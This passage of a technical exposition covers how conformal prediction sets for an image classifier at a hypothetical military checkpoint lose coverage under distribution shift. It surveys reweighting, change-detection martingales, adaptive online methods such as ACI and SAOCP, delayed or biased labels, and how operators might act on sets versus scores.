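Here Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. R turns a sequence into its list of nonconformity scores. The engineer fixes a weight w_i between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance. In ordinary conformal prediction, every weight is 1.

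The symbol d_TV stands for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

d_TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

Total variation distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At the checkpoint, the probability that an image was taken at night was 10% in the calibration set and is now 60%. If only the mix of night and other images has changed, no other event's probability differs by more, so the distance is 0.5.

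When the cases are independent, each distance in the sum is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between calibration case i and the new case. For d = 0.5 this is 0.75, so with a large calibration set the bound guarantees only about 15% coverage, although true coverage is 70%. The bound is tighter for small changes. If nights go from 10% to 12% of cases, it guarantees about 86%, and true coverage is 89.2%.

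The engineer can't compute the bound in the field, because it depends on the true distribution of the next vehicle's score. Estimating that distribution requires many labelled cases from the new conditions, and an engineer who had those could recalibrate instead. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that no method can guarantee coverage for a new case that doesn't resemble the old ones without further assumptions. The theory also doesn't show whether coverage will rise or fall, and it rises if the new images are easier.

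A rough idea of how conditions change is enough to choose useful weights. If conditions drift slowly, recent cases should get more weight. If each step back in time increases the distance from the new case by at most ε and multiplies the weight by ρ, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), which is two percentage points for ε = 0.0001 and ρ = 0.99. After an abrupt change k cases ago, the loss is at most ρ^k. With the same ρ, this limit is 37 percentage points after 100 labelled vehicles and 5 after 300.

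Weighting shrinks the effective calibration set and often makes the lists longer. With ρ = 0.99, the weights never add up to more than 99, however many old cases the engineer keeps. If all the weights were zero, the bound on the loss of coverage would be zero, but every list would contain every label.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on numerical predictions, where the prediction set is a range instead of a list of labels. On two and a half years of Australian electricity data, with a 90% target, coverage was 85.2% with the ordinary method and 89.0% with the weighted method. When the same data were shuffled, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, so the loss came from changes over time. In another test, they used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed in the 2020 US presidential election in 1,957 counties in other time zones. The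 ordinary method's coverage was 74.3%.

### What the repairs require

Covariate shift has a more exact repair for an engineer who knows how the inputs have changed. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues, weights each calibration case by a likelihood ratio:

w(x) = (how often images like x occur now) / (how often they occurred in the calibration set)

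A night image gets a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and a day image 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44. With 1,000 calibration images, the 100 night images have a total weight of 600 and the 900 day images 400, which matches the new traffic. The threshold is now the score that covers 90% of the weight rather than 90% of the images. The new image's own weight also counts, as if its score were infinitely high, which serves the same purpose as the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. Average coverage returns to 90%, but it can still be lower at night than during the day.

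*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting makes coverage more variable because it reduces the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb estimates that size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives about 265 for the 1,000 images.

An engineer can separate day images from night images with a clock, but few changes are that easy to identify. For haze or a new lens, the engineer has to estimate the likelihood ratio between new and old images from unlabelled new ones, for example by training a second classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the calibration set has no hazy images, there are none to weight more heavily. Correcting for a change that has not happened is also risky. Barber and colleagues note that likelihood-ratio weights carry no guarantee when the cases were exchangeable all along,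 whereas their own fixed weights keep the full 90% coverage guarantee.

Estimated ratios can also be so large that a few images determine the threshold. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) limits this by capping the weights. The paper tested wildlife cameras, which are fixed in place like the checkpoint's camera, and moved the system to new locations. The coverage target was 80%. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short of it on average, while three corrected methods came close. Coverage varied least over 30 trials when the weights were capped.

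For label shift, the weights depend on the label instead of the image. If carriers go from 5% to 40% of the traffic, each carrier in the calibration set gets a weight of 8. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, showed how to reweight when the engineer has only unlabelled images from the new setting. The engineer can estimate the new frequencies from the classifier's known error rates and its predictions on those images. Suppose it classifies 70% of carriers and 2% of other vehicles as carriers. If it now classifies 29.2% of all vehicles as carriers, carriers must be 40% of the traffic, because 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.292. This method fails if the carriers also look different, for instance because they have new camouflage. An engineer who already has a valid threshold for each label needs no weights, since 90%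 coverage for every label still holds when only the label frequencies change.

An army with many checkpoints could prepare for a new one by treating each site, rather than each image, as one data point. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) studied prediction sets that must include each label often enough at nearly every site, including sites that supplied no training data. They proved that if sites can differ in any way, the usual statistical argument can't show that good results at known sites will carry over to new ones, even for linear predictors with two input variables. The argument works if the sites share enough structure, such as bell-shaped variation with a common form, but the required number of sites still grows with the square of the number of labels.

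Adversarial changes call for a different kind of repair, because the attacker chooses the worst image rather than drawing one at random. The engineer has to fix a limit on the attack, usually a radius r:

‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ r

where x is the true image, x̃ the altered one, and the double bars mean the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains the first well-known method, which Asaf Gendler and colleagues proposed in 2021. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages their nonconformity scores. After a change of scale, a pixel change of size r can move the averaged score by at most r/σ, where σ is the strength of the noise. The engineer raises the threshold by that amount, so a true label that would have passed on the clean image still passes on the altered one.

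The original guarantee had a gap because a computer can only estimate the average from a limited number of noisy copies. A corrected version allows for the estimation error, but according to *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) it often returns sets that list every label. That paper replaces the noise with software that calculates how much a network's output can change. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) instead derives worst-case limits on the smoothed scores. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes two ways to apply such limits. The system can give each label of a new image the best score that any clean image within the radius could have had, or the engineer can calibrate on the worst scores that the clean calibration images could have had under attack. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025)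 reduces the computation by using a single noisy copy.

All of these guarantees cover only changes within the radius. The attack in the last paper is "imperceptible noise", whereas a camouflage net over a tank makes a large, visible change to the image. A radius wide enough to include the net would probably also include images of other vehicles, and the sets would have to list them all. At a checkpoint, robust sets therefore protect against tampering with the image file but not against disguise.

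### Measured losses on images

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) corrupted ImageNet photographs for an experiment with human labellers, reported in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They had calibrated RAPS, the method that penalizes long lists, on clean photographs with a coverage target of 95%. The last column of the table gives the median list length for images on which the model did badly.

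| Corruption | Top label right | Coverage | Median length, hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 96% | 15 |
| Defocus blur | 52% | 91% | 59 |
| Snow | 51% | 86% | 41 |
| Frost | 43% | 76% | 46 |
| Zoom blur | 38% | 73% | 44 |
| Glass blur | 29% | 72% | 63 |

The lists grew to three or four times their original length, which offset part of the loss. Coverage under fog was still 94%, though the table omits fog because the paper reports no list lengths for it. Defocus blur and snow reduced accuracy almost equally, but coverage was five points lower with snow, so accuracy alone doesn't predict how much coverage falls.

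Models that learn from captioned images on the web might be expected to cope better, since they have seen drawings and odd viewpoints as well as tidy photographs. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, tested three of them, calibrating on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a target of 90%. These are the results with APS, which adds up softmax scores from the top of the list:

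| New images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Paintings and other renditions | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Photographs chosen because models fail on them | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The simple score, one minus the softmax score, did much worse, with coverage of 77% to 84% on sketches and 29% to 45% on the hardest photographs. That matters because engineers often choose this score for its short lists. Longer lists did not guarantee the target coverage. CLIP's APS lists grew from an average of 11.6 labels on ordinary photographs to 15.6 on the newer ones, but coverage was still slightly below target.

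For sketches, the sets contained the true label 86% of the time on average, but in some categories they almost always missed it. Coverage was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the thousand categories, where chance alone would have put almost none, and it was zero for the worst. The average stayed high because the sets contained the true label 97% to 99% of the time when the model's top label was right. When the top label was wrong, which is when an operator needs the alternatives, the sets contained the true label 65% to 75% of the time.

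Sharma and Dutta found no way to tell from the original photographs which categories would fail on sketches. A category's coverage, accuracy and confidence on the photographs were almost unrelated to whether it failed. Calibrating a separate threshold for each category on photographs did not help. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% did not help either, as CLIP's worst category reached only 31% coverage with lists of 453 labels. A method that realigns the scores using unlabelled sketches restored average coverage to about 90% but left the worst category at zero. Only calibration on labelled sketches from every category made a large difference, and the worst category still reached just 75%. Good coverage of carriers at the checkpoint in July is therefore weak evidence about coverage of carriers in December.

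Methods designed to handle distribution shift also have limits. *WQLCP* (2025) adjusts both the scores and the threshold, but one version had only 65% coverage on the hardest ImageNet photographs, with 12 labels per list. Some changes do little harm. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that coverage held up for online comments about different demographic groups and for product reviews by different users.

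The most dependable way to restore coverage in these studies is to recalibrate on labelled data from the new setting, but this also takes the most work. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue images from three clinics. When they used it on images from two other clinics, coverage fell below the target. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics brought coverage back to the target. They add that someone has to repeat this for every new setting, which may be a heavy burden.

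### Detecting a change

An engineer can test for a loss of exchangeability while the system is in use. The usual tool is a conformal test martingale, which Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced in 2003. *WATCH* (2025), which presents a method for monitoring deployed models, describes the test as a series of bets against exchangeability.

Once a vehicle's true label is known, the system computes a p-value for it by comparing it with the earlier cases. As long as the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it after each case by a factor that is larger for lower p-values, such as 1.5 − p. With that factor, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the stake by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average multiplier is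 exactly 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If night falls and the p-values cluster near zero, the stake grows quickly. Nineteen p-values of 0.05 in a row take it past 1,000.

The alarm level follows from Ville's inequality, which *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) gives in this form:

P(the stake ever reaches b) ≤ 1/b

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives an example with the alarm set at 1,000. At that level, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.1%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts. The engineer can therefore check after every vehicle, whereas checking that often with an ordinary significance test would produce far too many false alarms.

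An alarm does not prove that coverage has fallen, because the test can also react to images that have become easier or to changes that barely affect coverage. Barber and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no outcome whose probability alternates between slightly above and slightly below one half. With enough data, a test can detect that the order matters, but if the probability is only 1 percentage point above or below one half, coverage falls by at most 4 percentage points.

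The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that a drastic change can leave the p-values evenly spread, so no test based on them will detect it. A set misses the true label exactly when that label's p-value is at or below α, so if the sets and the test use the same scores and the p-values stay evenly spread, average coverage stays at 90%. But the misses may have shifted from trucks to carriers. A separate test for each label would detect that shift, though slowly for rare labels.

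The test also needs true labels, and checkpoint staff may learn them only for the vehicles they stop. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that if a model keeps adapting to incoming images, its scores may not be exchangeable even if the traffic is. An alarm does not enlarge the prediction sets, so someone still has to recalibrate, or the system needs a rule that adjusts the threshold as outcomes come in.

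### Confidence scores under the same changes

Loss of coverage is no reason to return to a single score such as "truck, 45%", because a calibrated confidence score also describes frequencies in past data and fails for the same reasons. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that label shift degrades calibration as well as coverage. Hekler and colleagues tested temperature scaling on corrupted photographs and found that it is not a safe remedy.

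Suppose image B's softmax scores are the true probabilities when carriers are 5% of the traffic. If carriers rise to 40% and the other vehicles decline in proportion, the true probabilities for image B become 87% for carrier and 9% for truck. The answer "truck, 45%" is then badly wrong, but the set "truck or armoured carrier" has a 96% chance of being right.

The set has no such advantage on a clearer image with scores of 0.80 for truck and 0.10 for carrier. The cut-off of 0.15 from the earlier example leaves only "truck" in the set. After the change, the true probability of a truck is 37%, so this set is as misleading as the display "truck, 80%". The same label weights would correct both.

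Sets have a practical advantage when images get worse because they can grow. Under glass blur, the RAPS sets that Zhang and colleagues tested contained the true label 72% of the time, compared with 55% for a fixed list of the ten highest-scored labels. Part of that lead came from showing more labels, and a checkpoint with five kinds of vehicle has little room for longer lists. A confidence score can also serve as a warning if it falls as the image gets worse. Both displays are dangerous when the model stays confident on images it gets wrong, because the operator sees a high score or a single label, as on a clear day.

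## Methods that adjust the sets as outcomes come in

Reweighting the calibration cases works only if the engineer knows, or can estimate, how conditions have changed. If the true label arrives soon after each case, the system can correct its sets without that knowledge, by making them longer after a miss and shorter after a hit. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the rule on which most later methods build, known as ACI:

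α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate and α_t is the working error rate, which the system uses to build the set for case t. The term err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is a step size the engineer chooses.

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, suppose the working error rate starts at 0.100. A miss lowers it by 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, to 0.082. A hit raises it by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, so nine hits offset one miss. The system then builds the next vehicle's set in the usual way, but at the new rate.

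### What the operator would notice

The operator would see different lists for the same image on different days. With the 19 calibration photographs from the earlier example, image B, the hazy one, would get these lists:

| Outcomes since the start | Working error rate | List for image B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hits in a row | 0.300 | empty |
| 75 hits in a row | 0.250 | truck |
| none | 0.100 | truck, armoured carrier |
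| 1 miss | 0.082 | truck, armoured carrier, bus |
| 3 misses in a row | 0.046 | all five vehicles |

With 1,000 calibration cases, the list would change in smaller steps. The lists grow faster than they shrink. After three misses, two hits remove the tank and the tractor, but the bus stays until there have been 27 hits.

This weakens one of the arguments for prediction sets, that a longer list means the image is harder. Under ACI, the length also depends on the outcomes for the last few dozen vehicles. An operator who doesn't know this could take five labels for image B as a sign of something odd in the picture, or the single label "truck" after a quiet week as a sign that the picture is clear. The softmax scores for image B are the same in every row of the table.

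### The long-run guarantee

ACI's guarantee needs no exchangeability, and its proof is mostly addition. After T vehicles with M misses, the updates add up to

α_(T+1) = α_1 + γ(αT − M)

which rearranges to

M/T − α = (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT)

The left side is the gap between the actual error rate and the target. The right side is small for large T as long as the working error rate can't run away, and it can't. Below 0, the set contains every label, so the next case is a hit and the rate goes up. Above 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and the rate goes down. No single step is larger than γ, so the working error rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore

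|M/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT)

For the numbers above and 1,000 vehicles, this limit is 0.92/20, or 4.6 percentage points. The error rate can be that far below the target, but an error rate above the target matters more, and the same equation shows that it can be at most (0.1 + 0.02)/20, or 0.6 points, too high. There can be no more than 106 misses in 1,000 vehicles, even if an enemy chooses each vehicle to cause a miss.

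The proof assumes that a list of every label includes the true one. If the enemy sends a type of vehicle that the classifier has no label for, each vehicle of that type counts as a miss, whatever labels the list contains, and the working error rate keeps falling.

Showing the top label in place of an empty list causes a problem here, because the working error rate can then keep rising past 1. If the classifier's top label is right 97% of the time, the rate climbs by about 0.0014 per vehicle and reaches roughly 14 after 10,000 vehicles. If fog then arrived, the system would need hundreds of misses before the lists began to grow. Capping the rate at 1 prevents this and keeps the limit on excess misses.

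*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes ACI's guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it covers only the average over the whole stream, so misses can still cluster. Suppose 200 vehicles pass in clear weather without a miss. The working error rate rises to 0.5, and the sets shrink. Then a column of twenty tanks arrives, and all twenty sets omit the correct label. The rate falls to 0.14, which is still too high for the sets to include every label. Coverage over the 220 vehicles is 91%, which is above target.

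A useless rule that ignores the image and shows either every label or none can also meet this average. In 2022, Osbert Bastani and colleagues made the related objection that ACI's errors may cancel out because it keeps overcorrecting, producing lists that are too long and then too short, rather than because it finds the right length.

To rule out such behaviour, researchers use a second measure, regret. Let S be the nonconformity score of the true label and s the threshold that the system used. The loss for that case is

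loss = max(0.9 × (S − s), 0.1 × (s − S))

for a 90% target, so a threshold that is too low costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Regret is the total loss minus the total for the best fixed threshold in hindsight. If S is always 0.3, a fixed threshold of 0.3 has no loss at all. The useless rule alternates between thresholds of 1 and 0 and loses 0.09 per case on average, so its regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of cases. ACI is closely tied to this loss. Each update is a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on the last case, and with a suitable step size its regret per case shrinks towards zero.

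In tests, ACI did better than its guarantee requires. Gibbs and Candès used it to predict how much stock prices would swing from day to day, with a coverage target of 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis, coverage with a fixed error rate fell far below target, while ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. ACI performed well on all 12 stocks they examined. In a replay of the 2020 US election night, with some 3,000 counties reporting from east to west, coverage with a fixed error rate dropped whenever the count reached a new time zone, while ACI's coverage stayed near 90%.

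The choice of nonconformity score still mattered. ACI's coverage moved much further from the target when the stock-market errors were not scaled by the predicted size of the swings. These tests also measured coverage over windows of 300 to 500 cases, which can hide a run of twenty bad cases.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step gives a tighter guarantee, since γ is in the denominator, but it also makes the lists unstable. A small step makes the system slow to react. The ideal step depends on how quickly conditions change, which the engineer usually doesn't know in advance. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 because it worked in their tests. At that value, a miss lowers the working error rate by only 0.0045, and after 1,000 cases the error rate is guaranteed only to be within about 18 points of the target.

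Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) measured the trade-off on numerical forecasts in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*. In one simulated series, where each error was close to the one before, coverage was 72.6% with no adjustment, 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. The larger step also produced more ranges that covered every possible number, equivalent to a list with every label. When the data are exchangeable, adjusting only does harm, but the harm is small. For errors that follow a bell curve and a 99% target, the ranges were 1.6% longer at γ = 0.03 and 3.4% longer at γ = 0.05.

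When Zaffran and colleagues always picked the step size that had done best so far, coverage fell below target, because a step size that has just had a run of short ranges is slightly more likely to miss next. Their method, AgACI, runs ACI with many step sizes in parallel and averages the resulting ranges, giving more weight to the versions that have done well. In the main simulations, its coverage was never below 89.8%. On French electricity prices for 2019, its coverage was slightly above the 90% target. Its ranges there were shorter than those from a fixed error rate but slightly longer than those from ACI with a well-chosen step size.

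AgACI gives old and recent performance similar weight, so it can be slow to change step size. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, proposed DtACI to correct this. It runs eight versions of ACI with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128. After each case, it reduces each version's weight according to its loss, then divides a small part of the total weight equally among all versions. This lets a version that has performed poorly for months quickly gain the most weight when conditions change.

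Gibbs and Candès compared AgACI and DtACI on simulated data with small jumps, then large ones, then small ones again. AgACI was slow to increase its step in the second period and never reduced it in the third, when its coverage errors were large. DtACI adjusted its step both times. When the data did not change at all, AgACI was slightly better, because DtACI's step can never shrink to zero. DtACI's average coverage can also stay slightly off target however long it runs, though they found this bias too small to matter in their examples.

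The original DtACI picks one of its versions at random for each case, so an operator could see two different lists for the same image within a minute. A second form avoids this random variation by averaging the versions, and its results are nearly identical.

Some methods shrink the step over time, because a constant step keeps changing the length of the lists even in stable conditions. Scale-free online gradient descent (SF-OGD) adjusts the threshold instead of the working error rate, and divides each step by a total that grows with every case. For nonconformity scores between 0 and 1 and a 90% target, one miss raises the threshold by about 0.17 after 100 cases, 0.055 after 1,000 and 0.017 after 10,000. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates showed in 2024 that if the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold settles at the right value when the data are stable, and the long-run average guarantee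 still holds when they are not. After a year of stable conditions, however, the system will respond slowly to a change such as the first fog of winter, so someone has to reset it.

Conformal PID control (2023), by Angelopoulos, Candès and Ryan Tibshirani, addresses a different fault in ACI, which responds only after a miss. It borrows the three parts of a standard industrial controller. One responds to the latest outcome, another to the accumulated excess of misses, and the third to a forecast of the next nonconformity score. If images at the checkpoint get harder every evening, the forecast could lengthen the lists before the evening's first miss.

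### Guarantees over shorter periods

An average over a year is of little use to an operator on a four-hour shift. DtACI limits the loss over windows of one length, which the engineer chooses in advance. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends this to windows of every length at once.

SAOCP starts a new copy of SF-OGD at every case and gives it a limited lifetime. Most copies last only a few cases, but every second one lasts twice as long, every fourth one four times as long, and so on. SAOCP combines the thresholds of the copies still running, weighted by their performance. After a sudden change, some of these copies are always recent enough to have processed few cases from the old conditions.

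For T cases in total, with nonconformity scores between 0 and 1, they proved that the regret in any window of k cases is at most

15 × √(k × (log T + 1))

This limit on regret grows more slowly than the window, so regret per case falls as the window gets longer. But for a shift at a checkpoint, the limit is too large to be useful. With 1,000 vehicles and a window of 100, it is about 420, while the total loss over 100 vehicles can't exceed 90. A limit on regret also doesn't imply a limit on misses. Bhatnagar and colleagues needed extra assumptions about how the scores behave to prove that coverage is close to target in every window.

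The case for using SAOCP in practice therefore rests on experiments. One experiment used 4,227 daily time series from economics, industry and other fields, with a 90% coverage target. The table gives the results for one forecasting model, with each series scaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column is the gap between coverage and target in the worst stretch of 20 forecasts.

| Method | Coverage | Width of range | Worst gap |
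|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from all past scores | 76.9% | 0.184 | 46.6 points |
| More weight on recent scores | 81.8% | 0.183 | 42.0 points |
| DtACI | 84.6% | 0.169 | 30.8 points |
| DtACI, adjusting the threshold directly | 87.5% | 0.169 | 24.0 points |
| SF-OGD | 87.3% | 0.173 | 24.6 points |
| SAOCP | 86.9% | 0.162 | 21.3 points |

SAOCP had the shortest ranges and the smallest worst gap, but a gap of 21.3 points still means about 69% coverage in a typical worst stretch. Chance explains part of this, since four or five misses in 20 are not rare at a true error rate of 10%. Adjusting the threshold directly also helped. A method that adjusts a working error rate can only set the threshold to a score that has already occurred, so if new errors are larger than all past scores, it can cover them only with a range that includes every possible value.

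Bhatnagar and colleagues also tested photographs, which are closer to the checkpoint. They ran a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet and on a smaller set with 200 categories, and switched between clean and badly corrupted images every 500 images. SAOCP and SF-OGD kept coverage over 100 images closest to 90%, especially just after each switch. The lists were about as long as with the other adaptive methods, and on ImageNet SAOCP's tended to be shorter than SF-OGD's. The system learned the true label after every photograph, which few checkpoints could manage. (An R package, *AdaptiveConformal* (2023), implements AgACI, SF-OGD, SAOCP and DtACI, the last under its earlier name, FACI.)

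### Labels that are late, missing or wrong

Gibbs and Candès noted in 2021 that their method requires the true answer after each case, and that in many settings the answer arrives late or in batches. Suppose the twenty tanks pass before anyone at the checkpoint learns what they were. With immediate feedback and a working error rate of 0.1, six misses would have been enough to make the next set include every label. With late feedback, the sets can miss all twenty tanks. The outcomes then arrive together and lower the working error rate by 20 × 0.018 = 0.36, to −0.26. Every set then includes every label until 130 hits bring the rate back to zero.

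*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that guarantees of this kind still hold when labels arrive up to D cases late, but their terms that depend on the step size become D times as large. An engineer can compensate with a smaller step, but the sets then adjust more slowly. The paper's experiments use a delay of one case.

Another approach is to run n copies of the method in turn, where labels are never more than n cases late. The first copy handles cases 1, n + 1, 2n + 1 and so on, the second starts at case 2, and each copy gets the label for one case before handling its next. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes this for a method whose regret over T cases grows as T^(2/3). Each copy handles only T/n cases, so the total regret is larger by a factor of n^(1/3). A delay of 27 vehicles therefore triples it.

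*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) distinguishes labels that are late but sure to arrive from labels that may never come. Labels can be missing because resources are limited. For example, staff might have to follow a vehicle to identify it, and they can follow only a few at a time. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) presents a method for this problem that jointly chooses the prediction sets, which cases to track, and how long to track them. The method aims to make the long-run loss approach the target despite the missing labels.

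*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) examine another problem, wrong labels. ACI brings the recorded error rate to 10%, even if the true rate is different. If staff overlook half of the misses, the true error rate settles at 20%. If they record every miss but also mark 5% of the hits as misses, it settles at about 5%, and the lists are longer than necessary. A system that assumes a hit whenever staff report nothing will constantly record misses as hits.

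### Labels that depend on what the operator does

At a checkpoint, the missing labels are not random. Staff learn what a vehicle is when they stop it, and they are less likely to stop one whose list contains only "truck". If they let that vehicle through and it is an armoured carrier, the system does not record the miss. The update rule is therefore least likely to receive the most harmful misses.

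Suppose staff stop half of the vehicles, and the sets contain the true label for 96% of those and 84% of the rest. Overall coverage is 90%, but the system receives outcomes only for the stopped vehicles, so it measures an error rate of 4%. ACI then shrinks the sets until they miss the true label for 10% of the stopped vehicles. The guarantee still holds for those vehicles, but coverage for the rest falls below 84%.

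Late labels cause the same problem if the delay depends on the outcome. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) presents a method for monitoring coverage and proves that the method's guarantee still holds when labels are late, as long as the delay does not depend on the outcome. A checkpoint would violate this condition if it confirmed trucks within minutes but learned about a missed carrier only from an attack a week later.

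The most direct remedy is to inspect some vehicles at random, regardless of what is on their lists, and update only on those. Their outcomes then represent all traffic, and ACI's guarantee applies with T as the number of inspections. If staff inspect one vehicle in twenty, collecting the 1,000 outcomes in the earlier example takes 20,000 vehicles. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* describes a method that also selects which cases to label and receives no other labels.

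Operators also change their behaviour in response to the lists, so calibration data collected before the system was introduced may no longer apply. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) describes an online method that makes no assumptions about how people behave. The person first proposes a list, the system replies with its own, and this exchange can repeat several times. In the simplest version, the system has one threshold for labels the person has proposed and another for the rest. It adjusts these thresholds to limit how often it drops a true label that the person had proposed and how often it fails to add one that the person had missed.

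If an operator proposes "truck or bus" for image B, the second threshold determines whether the list also includes "armoured carrier". The method kept both error rates at the chosen levels, even as behaviour changed, in tests on medical diagnosis with a language model in the person's role and on picture puzzles with crowd workers. It needs the correct answer after every problem, but checkpoint staff have that only for the vehicles they stop.

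## What a set and a score each tell a person who must act

Even if 90% of the lists contain the true label, the operator still has to decide whether to stop each vehicle or let it pass. The right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Hullman and colleagues use statistical decision theory to compare how calibrated probabilities and prediction sets help with such choices.

A decision problem in this theory consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a loss for each combination of state and action. At the checkpoint, the states are the five kinds of vehicle. Suppose that inspecting any vehicle has a loss of 3. Letting a vehicle pass has a loss of 0 if it is a truck, bus or tractor, 10 if it is an armoured carrier, and 100 if it is a tank. Whether a decision is right depends on the information available at the time, so passing a vehicle with a one-in-a-thousand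 chance of being a carrier is the right decision even if it turns out to be one.

### From probabilities to an action

A risk-neutral operator, who wants the lowest average loss, chooses the action with the lowest expected loss:

expected loss of an action = Σ (probability of label y) × (loss of the action if y is true)

The expected loss is always 3 for inspecting and 10 × P(carrier) + 100 × P(tank) for passing. A carrier probability above 30% is enough to justify an inspection, as is a tank probability above 3%.

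This example uses two new images and assumes for now that their softmax scores are calibrated. With the threshold of 0.85 from the earlier example, a label goes on the list if its softmax score is at least 0.15.

| | Softmax scores | Set | Expected loss of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image C | truck 0.82, carrier 0.16, bus 0.02 | truck, carrier | 1.6 |
| Image D | truck 0.86, tank 0.14 | truck | 14 |

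An operator who sees all the scores can work out that C should be passed and D inspected, but a single confidence score is not enough for this. With "truck, 82%", the expected loss of passing the vehicle could be anywhere from 0, if the remaining 18% is all on buses, to 18, if it is all on tanks. With "truck, 86%", the range is 0 to 14. An operator who sees only the top score could justify passing a vehicle only if that score were 97% or more on a civilian label.

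Hullman and colleagues measure the value of a display by how much it could reduce the expected loss of an ideal user. Suppose the traffic is 60% trucks, 20% buses, 14% tractors, 5% carriers and 1% tanks. Without a display, the best policy is to pass every vehicle, with an average loss of 10 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.5. A perfect display would let the operator inspect only the military vehicles, with an average loss of 0.18. No display can therefore reduce the average loss by more than 1.32 per vehicle, and using one badly can lead to a higher loss than having none.

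### Ways of acting on a set

A set gives a risk-neutral operator no comparable rule, because it does not rank its members. Image B, the hazy one, has the same set as C, "truck or armoured carrier". But B's scores include 0.35 for carrier and 0.05 for tank, so the expected loss from passing it is 8.5. A risk-neutral operator who sees the scores would inspect B and pass C, while one who sees only the sets has to treat the two alike.

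Hullman and colleagues therefore model several strategies that people might use. One is to check a guess against the set. The operator starts with an idea of how common each vehicle is, gives 90% of the probability to the labels in the set and 10% to the others, and divides each part in proportion to the usual traffic:

P(y | set) = 0.9 × (usual share of y) / (total usual share of the labels in the set), for y in the set

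For image C, this makes the probability of a carrier 0.9 × 0.05/0.65, or about 7%. The calculation wrongly applies the 90% average to a single set. It also treats the possible sets as if they never overlapped, although a truck may appear alone in one set and with a carrier in another. Hullman and colleagues include the strategy because people may plausibly reason this way.

In a variation, the operator also considers labels similar to those on the list. For example, "armoured carrier" may make the operator think of a tank. Adding the tank to C's set doubles the estimated loss from passing to about 2.0, which is still below the loss from an inspection.

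Another strategy is to treat all members of the set as equally likely and everything else as impossible. A cautious operator might instead prepare for the worst member. The table compares the estimated loss from passing under each strategy with the cost of 3 for an inspection.

| How the operator decides | Image C | Image D |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the calibrated scores | 1.6, pass | 14, inspect |
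| Weighs the set by the usual traffic | 1.0, pass | 0.4, pass |
| Treats members as equally likely | 5, inspect | 0, pass |
| Prepares for the worst member | 10, inspect | 0, pass |

None of these strategies for using the set gives the right decision for D, because the tank is not on the list. For C, the decision depends on the strategy.

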